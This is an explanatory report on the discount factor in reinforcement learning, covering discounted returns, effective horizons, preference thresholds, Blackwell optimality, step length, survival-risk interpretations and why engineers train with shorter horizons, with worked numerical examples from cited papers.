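# The discount factor and diminishing rewards: what makes a learning agent greedy or prudent

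## What is a discount factor, and in what senses can a learning agent be greedy or prudent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment and after each action receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers have used this method to train programs to play Go and video games and to control robots. Nearly all such systems contain a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), that sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. An agent with a low γ favours immediate reward, while one with a high γ will accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

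Writers often call a low-γ agent greedy, and it is natural to call a high-γ agent prudent. Both words also have other meanings, some of which have nothing to do with the discount factor.

### An engine that wears out

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through a two-state problem in which an agent looks after a bus engine whose mileage is either low or high. In each period, the agent can keep the engine or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns a reward of 1, and the mileage then becomes high with probability one half. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine earns a reward of −0.5 and always returns the mileage to low.

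A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so if past breakdowns matter, the state has to record them. The agent's rule for acting is its policy. "Keep at low mileage, replace at high" is one policy for the engine, and "never replace" is another. Which is better depends on how far ahead one looks, since over a single period, keeping a worn engine that earns 0.2 is better than paying 0.5 to replace it.

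### The discounted return

The standard textbook of the field, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), sets out what the agent maximises in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The quantity is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the current step, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that directly follows the action at step t. That reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, and the one after that by γ², so a reward k steps ahead has the weight γᵏ⁻¹. Most environments involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes.

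If the agent replaces the worn engine from the earlier example, and the mileage then stays low long enough to earn two full rewards, its rewards over three periods are −0.5, 1 and 1. If it keeps the engine, it earns 0.2 in each period. With γ = 0.9, replacing is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21 and keeping is worth about 0.54, so replacing is better. With the same rewards but γ = 0.5, replacing is worth 0.25 and keeping is worth 0.35, so keeping is better.

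When γ = 0, every term after the first is zero, so the agent maximises only the next reward. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic" and say it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. Setting γ = 1 weighs all rewards equally, which is safe in tasks that are sure to end, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze. Researchers call one run of such a task an episode.

Discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero, so any limit on how far ahead an agent looks is a convention. The usual measure is the effective horizon, which is based on the return from a reward of 1 at every step forever, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). An agent with γ = 0.9 values that endless stream as much as ten undiscounted rewards of 1, so its effective horizon is 10 steps. The horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999.

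These figures are rough, because when γ is 0.9 or higher, 35 to 37 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the effective horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead uses a half-life, the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight, which gives much larger figures when that fraction is 1 per cent.

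| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

The columns differ by roughly a constant factor, and all of them grow very fast as γ approaches 1. For example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times as long. From here on, "effective horizon" means 1/(1−γ).

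### How γ enters every update

An agent cannot add up an endless series before each action. Most algorithms keep a running estimate of it, the value function V(s), which is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

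r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus γ times the average value of the next state under that action.

For the engine at γ = 0.9, Rawat gives values of 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. At high mileage, replacing the engine costs 0.5 and leads to a state worth 5.34, so replacement is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34 = 4.31. Keeping the worn engine for one more period and acting optimally afterwards is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08, which is 0.23 less. The value of taking a particular action in a particular state is called an action value, usually written Q(s, a).

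An agent that does not know the probabilities can learn the values from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the new state. Repeated updates carry the effect of a distant reward back to earlier states, multiplying it by γ for each step. Changing γ can therefore change all of the agent's estimates.

### Why discount at all

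OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of its introduction to reinforcement learning, raises an objection to discounting, which is that we want all the rewards. One reason to discount anyway is that an endless undiscounted sum may not be finite. A machine that earns 1 a day forever and a machine that earns 2 a day forever both total infinity, so we can't use the totals to choose between them. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and 20. Any γ below 1 keeps the total finite, provided the rewards are bounded.

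Discounting also helps value estimates converge. Rawat traces the result to the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1965 that one round of Bellman updates, applied to every state, shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of value estimates to at most γ times its former size. Since one of those sets can be the true values, the error after k rounds is at most γᵏ times the initial error, whatever the first guess. This bound halves in about seven rounds for γ = 0.9 but takes about 693 for γ = 0.999, so a longer horizon takes more computation. At γ = 1 the bound does not shrink. The argument also covers only exact updates on a full table of states, and Rawat notes that global convergence guarantees are missing outside that setting, where most modern systems with neural networks operate.

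The remaining reason to discount is that earlier rewards may be better. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, without discounting, and that shows no improvement however long it trains. Escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both return exactly 1, so the robot has no incentive to hurry. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and one on the twentieth 0.14. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) also argues that a preference for early rewards yields short paths, which save time and energy. A penalty of 1 for every step in the maze would also encourage the robot to escape quickly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) develops an interpretation of discounting in terms of risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that the rewards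 stop for good, an agent that maximises its expected undiscounted total should weight future rewards just as γ = 0.99 does.

### A fact about a person, or a setting

Economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences and try to measure it. In their standard model, as *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) describes it, a delay of t periods multiplies the utility of an outcome by δᵗ, where δ corresponds to γ. Paul Samuelson proposed the model in 1937. Tjalling Koopmans derived it in 1960 from conditions on a person's preferences, chiefly that earlier is better and that only relative delays matter, not calendar dates.

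*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) cites a large 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, which concluded that the constant-discount model of how people choose "has little empirical support". Pitis does not take this as a refutation, because people depart from rationality in regular ways and a standard of rational choice can still hold when they do. But he also notes that reinforcement learning researchers adopted a constant discount for practical reasons, and that nobody had established it as a model of what people want.

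Engineers often tune γ like any other setting, so its value need not reflect how much they care about later rewards. Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2023) remark in *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* that researchers often find it by trial and error. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023), which deals with reconstructing nerve pathways from brain scans, reports a grid search that mostly selected values of γ between 0.5 and 0.85, compared with the 0.9 to 0.99 that is usual in the field. The selected values give effective horizons of two to about seven steps. Earlier work on the same problem had favoured higher values but never tried anything below 0.85. OpenAI describes a practice in which an algorithm maximises the undiscounted return and uses γ only inside its value estimates, so γ doesn't express a preference for earlier rewards.

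### Greedy, and prudent

In the technical sense, a greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and it can do so with any amount of foresight. The engine agent with γ = 0.9 is both greedy and far-sighted when it compares 4.31 with 4.08, picks the action with the larger value, and accepts a reward of −0.5 today for a better engine tomorrow. With γ = 0, the same rule compares −0.5 with 0.2 and keeps the worn engine. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that correct values already include the consequences of all future behaviour, so looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally in the long run. Greedy action choice excludes exploration, which means trying an action that looks worse in order to learn more about it.

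*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which agents that are equally greedy in the technical sense choose differently depending on γ. At a fork, the right branch yields rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². When γ is very small, an agent goes left because the 50 is discounted to almost nothing. It goes right at intermediate values, but left again when γ is very close to 1, because the −50 then cancels almost all of the 50.

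Many authors nevertheless use "greedy" to mean short-sighted. *Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Technology* (2026) describes discounting as favouring "greedy" strategies that aim for short-term rewards, and Dawid and colleagues write that an algorithm may settle for a greedy policy as γ approaches 0. This usage is understandable, since computer scientists call any procedure greedy if it is based only on immediate considerations. The two meanings coincide only at γ = 0.

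In everyday speech, greed means wanting more however much one already has. This differs from both senses above, and this report calls it acquisitive. The return is a weighted sum of rewards in which each weight depends only on when the reward arrives. A unit of reward at a given time therefore adds the same amount whether the agent has already collected nothing or a million units, and nothing in the return corresponds to having enough.

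Two meanings of "greedy" conflict in the tractography work. Agents there sometimes circled inside the brain's white matter because a longer path collected more reward, which is acquisitive behaviour. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* suggests that a lower γ may discourage the circling, and describes its effect as making the agents "more greedy". This makes sense if "greedy" means short-sighted, since the acquisitive meaning would make the claim nearly contradictory. The suggestion is a hypothesis offered to explain the low settings of γ, and it was not tested separately.

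"Prudent" also has several meanings. It can mean far-sighted, which depends on γ, or restrained, which means slowing down or stopping when one has enough. Economists also call people prudent if they save more when their future income becomes less certain, which is known as precautionary saving. From here on, "short-sighted" and "far-sighted" refer only to the weight an agent puts on later rewards, and "acquisitive" and "restrained" refer only to how much it takes. "Greedy" on its own refers only to choosing the action with the highest estimated value.

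## At what discount factor does an agent give up a small reward now for a larger one later?

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after k more steps, and the choice affects nothing else. The reward of 1 counts in full, while the reward of 10 counts as 10γᵏ. The agent therefore waits if 10γᵏ is greater than 1, and the two options are equally good when

γ = (1/10)^(1/k)

An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 later breaks even at a discount factor of 0.79 if the delay is 10 steps, and 0.977 if it is 100. An agent with γ = 0.9 will wait 10 steps, because the larger reward then has a discounted value of 3.5, more than the 1 available now. It will not wait 100 steps, because the discounted value falls below 0.001.

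If the later reward is R times as large as the immediate one and arrives k steps after it, the break-even discount factor γ is (1/R)^(1/k). The agent waits at any γ above this value.

| Later reward, as a multiple of the immediate one | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9905 | 0.9990 | 0.99990 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 0.9931 | 0.99931 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.977 | 0.9977 |
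| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.933 | 0.9931 |

The γ an agent needs in order to wait depends much more on the delay than on the size of the later reward. Waiting 100 steps for a reward 1,000 times as large takes about the same γ as waiting 10 steps for one twice as large, because ten doublings multiply a reward by about 1,000.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that (1−γ)/γ can serve as an interest rate. At the break-even value of γ = 0.977, the rate is about 2.3 per cent a step, which makes a sum about ten times as large in 100 steps. The agent waits if the reward on offer grows faster than this rate.

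The agent's choice depends on the size of the later reward as well as on the effective horizon. At γ = 0.977 the effective horizon is only 44 steps, yet the agent is almost willing to wait 100 steps because the later reward is so large. To wait the same 100 steps for a reward only 10 per cent larger than the immediate one, it needs an effective horizon of about 1,050 steps.

The later option may also be better because it is more certain. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) give an example with a quick route that reaches the goal only some of the time and a sure route that takes one extra step, or occasionally two. If the quick route works nine times in ten and the sure route needs the second extra step one time in ten, the break-even γ is about 0.91 by their formulas. Below that value, the agent accepts a one-in-ten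 chance of failure to save a step.

### Why behaviour switches at thresholds

The bus engine from Rawat's survey has a threshold too. With γ left as a symbol, the Bellman equation gives a worn engine the value 0.2/(1−γ) if the agent never replaces it. If the agent replaces it whenever it is worn, the value is (1.25γ − 0.5) / ((1−γ)(1+0.5γ)). The advantage of replacing is the difference between the two:

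(1.15γ − 0.7) / ((1−γ)(1+0.5γ))

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so the sign depends only on 1.15γ − 0.7, which is zero at γ = 0.609. An agent with γ = 0.60 runs the worn engine forever, and one with γ = 0.62 replaces it every time. As γ increases from 0.62 to 0.9, the value of a worn engine rises from 0.55 to 4.31, but the agent's behaviour does not change.

The same argument works for any task with finitely many states and actions (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*). Under a fixed policy, the values of the states solve a set of linear equations, one for each state, and each solution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero at only finitely many points unless the policies are equally good there at every γ. There are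 also only finitely many policies that pick a single action in each state. The range from 0 to 1 therefore splits into a finite number of intervals, and within each interval a single policy stays optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher credit this result to Richard Smallwood, who published it in 1966.

A task can have several thresholds, and the agent may return to a policy it gave up at a lower γ, as it did in the fork with rewards of 0, 50 and −50. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe another case, in which an agent can take 1 at once or follow a path that yields 0, then 6, then −8. The path is worth 6γ − 8γ², which equals 1 at γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. The agent follows the path if γ is between those values and takes the 1 if γ is below or above them. They also prove that, for any even number of thresholds placed anywhere between 0 and 1, there is a task with two policies in which the agent switches at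 each threshold. They plot an example with thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Descartes' rule of signs, a standard result about polynomials, limits how many times an agent's preference between two fixed streams of rewards can switch as γ rises. If we subtract one stream from the other step by step, the preference can switch at most as many times as the differences change sign. For 1 now against 10 later, the differences are −1, then zeros, then 10. They change sign once, so there is one threshold. For the path with 6 and −8, the differences are −1, 6 and −8. They change sign twice, so there can be two thresholds. A higher γ therefore reliably favours options whose losses come first and whose gains come later, but it can count against an option with further losses at the end.

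### An agent offered 4 a step or 1,000 every sixth step

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested an agent that faced this choice repeatedly. At every step, it could take a reward of 4 and return to the starting state, or move one state further along a path. An agent that always kept moving earned 1,000 every sixth step and nothing on the steps between.

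The agent was a version of AIμ, a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works, so ignorance of the environment could not explain a short-sighted choice. It planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures to estimate the value of each action. The search used 10,000 samples and looked up to 10 steps ahead. Lamont and colleagues ran the agent for 200 steps at each γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in increments of 0.1.

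For every γ up to 0.4, the agent took the reward of 4 each time and finished with a total of 792. At 0.6 and above, it always followed the path and finished with 33,000, about 42 times as much. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two policies.

We can compare this with the calculated threshold. A reward of 4 at every step is worth 4/(1−γ). If the first 1,000 arrives five steps later than the first 4 would have, the path to the 1,000 is worth 1,000γ⁵/(1−γ⁶), and the two values are equal at γ = 0.36. If it arrives six steps later, the numerator becomes 1,000γ⁶ and the threshold rises to 0.44.

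The formal definition of the environment implies that the large reward comes five steps after the first. But Lamont and colleagues remark that a search has to look at least seven steps ahead to find the large reward, which would put it six steps after the first. The run at γ = 0.4 fits six steps better, because a five-step delay would put the threshold at 0.36, and the agent should then already have been far-sighted at 0.4.

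Neither count explains the run at 0.5, where the 4s are worth 8 and the path is worth about 16 or 32. Lamont and colleagues think the discounted values were probably too close together for the inexact search to separate. Although the values differ by a factor of two or more, the gap is small on the scale the search uses. The algorithm divides each value estimate by the product of the search depth and the range of rewards, which is 10,000 here, so a gap of 8 becomes 0.0008. It then adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and with these settings the bonus can be about as large as the gap. An agent that computed the values exactly would have chosen the path at 0.5.

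Search depth also limits foresight, whatever the value of γ. Even with γ = 1, this agent looked only 10 steps ahead, so some of its plans included one large reward but not the next. With a search depth of four, no value of γ would have made it follow the path, because its simulations would never have reached the reward of 1,000.

### Blackwell optimality

A finite task has only finitely many thresholds, so raising the discount factor above the highest one doesn't change what the agent does. This idea goes back to Blackwell (1962). *Discrete Dynamic Programming* studied the difficult case of no discounting as the limit of discounted problems. A policy is now called Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and every finite task has at least one such policy.

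A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the average reward per step over an endless run, but that average is a much weaker standard because rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect it. In a maze where rewards stop after the exit, the average is zero whatever the robot does. The undiscounted total is a better standard, but it is the same for a quick escape as for a slow one. A Blackwell-optimal policy must be best at values of γ slightly below 1, where an earlier escape is worth slightly more, so it takes the surest route and, among equally sure routes, the quickest. Ayoub and colleagues use this property to train language models to reach correct answers with less text.

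Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest γ above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. This factor is 0.609 for the engine, so an agent with γ = 0.7 maintains the engine exactly as one with γ = 0.999 does. It is 0.977 for the choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 100 steps.

The definition has to cover every optimal policy because policies can tie. Grand-Clément and Petrik's example with 6 and −8 has a third option, worth exactly 1 at γ = 0.75 and less than 1 everywhere else. Taking the 1 at once is optimal from γ = 0.5 upwards, but at 0.75 an agent could equally choose the third option, which is worse at every higher γ. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 0.75. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that earlier authors often overlooked this difference.

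For a larger task, no short formula gives the last threshold, so researchers look for a value of γ that is certain to lie above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived such a bound from the number of states and the sizes of the numbers that describe the task. Their bound is extremely cautious, and for the two-state engine it is only about 4 × 10⁻²³ below 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) obtain a much tighter bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. Their bound for the engine is 0.996, which is usable but still well above the true value of 0.609.

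Better bounds cannot remove the problem entirely, because in some tasks the last threshold is very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a family of such tasks. In a simple example, an agent can do nothing and earn nothing, or give up 1 unit of reward to begin a series of coin flips. If it wins every flip, it earns 1 unit at each step forever. If it loses one, it returns to the start and must give up another unit to try again.

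With ten states, the agent needs nine wins in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 512. The discounted value of an endless reward of 1 per step equals the effective horizon, so the attempt is worthwhile only if that horizon exceeds about 520 steps, which is 512 to offset the odds plus a few more to offset the delay. Each extra state roughly doubles the required horizon. It is about 524,000 steps with twenty states and more than 500 million with thirty. An agent with γ = 0.999, whose effective horizon is 1,000 steps, would therefore play in the ten-state task but not in the twenty-state one, although playing is the better policy in the long run in both.

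These tasks rely on chance, but tasks without randomness can also be difficult. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that, in some of them, the gap between the last threshold and 1 shrinks faster than any fixed inverse power of the number of states.

Setting γ as close to 1 as a computer allows is risky. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that with finite numerical precision, an agent with γ very close to 1 may in practice optimize only for a weaker standard, such as the best average reward, and lose the finer distinctions that Blackwell optimality makes. They recommend a value above the last threshold but not too close to 1, which is hard to choose when the threshold is unknown.

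### The discount factor applies per step

All these thresholds depend on delays measured in steps, and a step has no fixed length. Blackwell described a system that someone observes "say once a day", so income n days ahead is weighted by the discount factor to the power n. If that person observed the system every hour and kept a factor of 0.9, a reward one day ahead would be weighted by 0.08 instead of 0.9.

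In a robot, one step is the time between decisions. With γ = 0.99 and 10 decisions a second, a reward one second away keeps 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 of its weight. At 60 decisions a second, the same reward keeps only 0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55. The effective horizon is 100 steps in both cases, but that is 10 seconds for the slower controller and less than 2 seconds for the faster one.

Changing how often a robot makes decisions can reverse its choice. Suppose the robot can have a reward of 1 now or 10 after ten seconds. At 10 decisions a second, the delay is 100 steps and the break-even γ is 0.977, so a robot with γ = 0.99 waits. At 60 decisions a second, the delay is 600 steps and the break-even γ is 0.996, so the same robot takes the 1. An engineer who speeds up the controller without changing γ makes the robot more short-sighted, perhaps unintentionally.

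To keep discounting rewards at the same rate per second when the step length changes, the engineer has to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. Going from 10 to 60 decisions a second makes each step one sixth as long, so 0.99 becomes 0.99^(1/6), or about 0.9983. So we can tell little about how far ahead a system looks from a γ of 0.99 unless we also know how long its steps are.

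### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

Under the risk interpretation of discounting, γ is the probability that the agent survives each step. The agent collects a reward k steps ahead only if it survives all k steps, which happens with probability γᵏ. The reward's expected value is therefore its size times γᵏ, as in the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples of such risks include someone shutting down a robot, an engine failing because of the weather, and the death of a living organism.

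If γ is the probability that an agent survives each step, the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the average number of rewards it collects before it stops. Waiting for a reward ten times as large makes sense if the agent has more than a one-in-ten chance of surviving to receive it. The chance of stopping at each step must therefore be below about 2.3 per cent for a 100-step wait, or about 21 per cent for a 10-step wait.

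On this reading, an agent that takes the smaller reward may value later rewards just as much as earlier ones but expect something to stop it before it reaches them. If the threshold is 0.44 in the environment that Lamont and colleagues built, the 4s would be the better choice for an agent with no preference for early rewards only if it faced more than a 56 per cent chance of being stopped at every step.

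If the agent also prefers earlier rewards for their own sake, its overall discount factor is that preference multiplied by its survival probability. When both are 0.99, the product is about 0.98, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50. Designers can count the same risk twice by mistake if they simulate random breakdowns in the environment and also lower γ to allow for them.

The equivalence holds only if the risk is the same in every state and after every action. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single γ may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on what the agent does. If a worn engine were more likely to fail permanently than a new one, the agent would have an extra reason to replace it, which a constant γ would not account for. The designer would have to include the failure in the environment as a state that yields no reward and that the agent can never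 leave. The agent must also know the size of the risk, since uncertainty about it can lead to hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay.

Real risks of being stopped are usually far too small to account for the values of γ in use. For example, a robot might make 10 decisions a second and have a 1-in-1,000 chance each hour of being shut down for good. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so the robot's chance of surviving each step is about 0.99999997. A γ of 0.99 would match a robot that survives ten seconds on average.

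## Why are agents often trained with a shorter horizon than their designers care about?

Engineers often lower γ because the agent then learns a better policy, even when they judge that policy by a measure that counts later rewards in full.

In Tetris, for example, a cleared line counts the same whenever it comes, so the natural discount factor is 1. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained players with approximate value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update but computes each value from features of the board because a table of every position would be far too large. The players cleared about 4,000 lines a game with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, although the effective horizon at the lower values is only six to eight pieces.

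The training discount factor is the γ that the learning algorithm uses, and the evaluation discount factor is the γ the designer uses to judge the result. In Tetris, the evaluation discount factor was 1, but the best training discount factor was about 0.86. The lower value helped because the agents' value estimates were wrong. An agent that knew its task exactly and computed without error would gain nothing from a lower training discount factor, because the policy that is optimal at the evaluation discount factor already has the highest possible score.

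### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose an agent has tried an action ten times and reached a good state seven times, although the true chance is one half. It overestimates that chance by 0.2, so it overvalues the action by 0.2 × γ × the difference in value between the good state and the alternative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that difference can be as large as the effective horizon. The same overestimate can cause an error of 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 it causes none, because the agent ignores where the action leads. The estimates for later states contain similar errors, which add up as the updates pass them back to earlier states.

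Statisticians would describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between bias and variance. A lower γ adds bias, because the agent solves a slightly different problem from the one its designer cares about. But it also reduces variance, because the agent's policy depends less on random variation in its data.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound on the combined loss. Their agent knows the rewards, which are never negative, and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of every action in every state. It then plans as if the estimates were exact. The loss is the difference in value between the best policy and the agent's policy, both judged in the real environment at the evaluation discount factor, in the state where that difference is largest. Writing H for the effective horizon in training and Hₑ for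 the one in evaluation, we can put their bound as

loss ≤ R(Hₑ − H) + 2RH² √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n )

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. N is the number of policies that are optimal at the training discount factor for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The bias term, R(Hₑ − H), is the most an agent can lose by planning with too short a horizon in a correct model. It is zero when the two horizons match. With rewards of up to 1, it is 90 for an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9 and evaluated at 0.99. On many tasks the agent loses much less. It loses nothing on the bus engine problem, because 0.9 and 0.99 are both above the engine's threshold.

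The other term covers errors in the estimated model, and it shrinks as n grows. It contains H twice because a wrong probability can make the agent misjudge a future worth up to RH, and the agent may repeat that mistake at every step of its horizon. The term also grows with N. At γ = 0, N is 1 (unless two actions tie), since immediate rewards alone determine the best action. Jiang and colleagues proved that N never falls as γ rises and eventually reaches at least A to the power S − 2. For ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the agent is more likely to overfit, which means picking a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

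Suppose a task has ten states, two actions, rewards of up to 1 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, with δ set to 5 per cent and N to its maximum of 1,024. With 1,000 samples of each action in each state, the bound is lowest at a training horizon of about 3 steps, or γ = 0.67. With 100,000 samples, it is lowest at about 30 steps, or γ = 0.97, so a horizon ten times as long needs a hundred times as much data. However, the bound is far too conservative for choosing γ in practice. With 1,000 samples, it guarantees only that the loss is below about 98.5, when no policy could lose more than 100.

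### More data, longer horizon

Jiang and colleagues also measured the best training discount factor directly. They generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and fixed the evaluation discount factor at 0.99. For each task, they drew 1,000 data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs, each with ten random actions. The agent estimated a model from the data and planned with it using discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

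As γ rose, the loss first fell and then rose again. The best γ increased with the number of runs in almost every task, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Those values give effective horizons of about two to three steps, compared with 100 in the evaluation. The horizons were probably this short partly because the tasks were random. Each action led to one of five states, out of ten, so the effect of a choice would have faded within a few steps, and the agent had little to gain from looking further ahead. With the same γ, an agent would do very badly on a task with a large reward 100 steps away.

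The best γ varied with the amount of data, so Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, in which the agent plans with one part of the data and checks the policy against a model built from the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at each data size. They warn that a small check set can favour short-sighted policies, because a model built from few samples makes the environment look less random than it is.

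Since the best γ rises with the amount of data, an agent that collects data as it learns could start short-sighted and become more far-sighted. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) trace schedules that raise γ during training to Prokhorov and Wunsch (1997), and note that OpenAI used one in 2018 for OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2. In deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, gradually raising γ can greatly reduce the number of learning steps. The designer can make the final γ as high as they like, so the agent need not stay short-sighted.

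More data does not remove every source of error. In Tetris, the players' values were wrong mainly because a formula with a limited set of features cannot fit every position. Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error and an approximation error, much like the two terms above. In standard bounds, the approximation error grows with the cube of the effective horizon, which would easily justify a lower γ. But Petrik and Scherrer showed that these bounds greatly exaggerate the error when γ is close to 1, so they looked for another explanation of why a lower γ helps.

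They found a partial explanation in the timing of the rewards. The board is ten squares wide and each piece covers four, so a player clears a line once every 2.5 pieces on average, whereas approximation errors arise with every piece. A lower γ therefore reduces the errors more than the rewards. This makes the Tetris result plausible but does not fully account for it. If the true discount factor is 0.99, their calculation supports lowering γ by 0.1 or more when the loss from approximation is at least 40 per cent of the largest conceivable return, which would be a very poor approximation.

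### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Amit and colleagues showed that lowering γ amounts to a familiar statistical technique. When an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r, it changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If γₑ is the evaluation discount factor, the same expression equals

(γ/γₑ) [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ − γ)/γ)V(s) ]

The factors γ/γₑ and γₑ/γ only rescale the update and the reward. The rest is an ordinary update at the evaluation discount factor, plus a final term that pulls the estimate towards zero. With γₑ = 0.99, this term is 10 per cent of the estimate at γ = 0.9 and 98 per cent at γ = 0.5. It has the same effect as a penalty on the square of each value estimate.

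Statisticians use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, and call this regularisation. The agent applies the pull each time it visits a state, so states it rarely visits get little regularisation. The equivalence therefore suggests that a low γ should work best when the data cover all the states about equally.

Amit and colleagues tested this on random tasks in a four-by-four grid, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. A lower γ gave more accurate values when the agent had little data. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid, because it then saw only a small part of the environment in a short run. However, they also cite a 2001 result by Sham Kakade that a low γ adds less bias in tasks where the agent's state soon stops depending on where it started. A short horizon may therefore do the least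 harm in tasks where the agent also needs it least.

They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored them by their undiscounted return. With all 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 worked best. With fewer steps, lower values usually did better, though the results varied a lot between robots.

An engineer who wants the agent to stay far-sighted can penalise large model parameters instead. In the grid tasks, this standard penalty improved the estimates about as much as a lower γ did. With the robots, it sometimes helped more and sometimes less. Lowering γ is therefore often one of several ways to regularise the model.

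Designers may also use a short horizon because the agent has limited information. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that shorter horizons may help especially when an agent sees only part of its environment's state.

### Why very low discount factors fail in deep learning

Very low values of γ often fail badly with neural networks. This is surprising if short horizons reduce errors, because a network's estimates are never exact. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) investigates why low values fail.

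The test used a row of 50 states with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right. Moving left was the best action in every state at every γ, so a short horizon added no bias. An agent that stored a separate value for each state learned this at every γ tested. Agents that shared parameters between neighbouring states, as neural networks do, failed when γ fell below a threshold, which was higher for agents that shared parameters more widely.

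A common explanation is that a low γ makes the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, too small. Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times as large, but the threshold barely moved. Adding 100 to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, also changed little.

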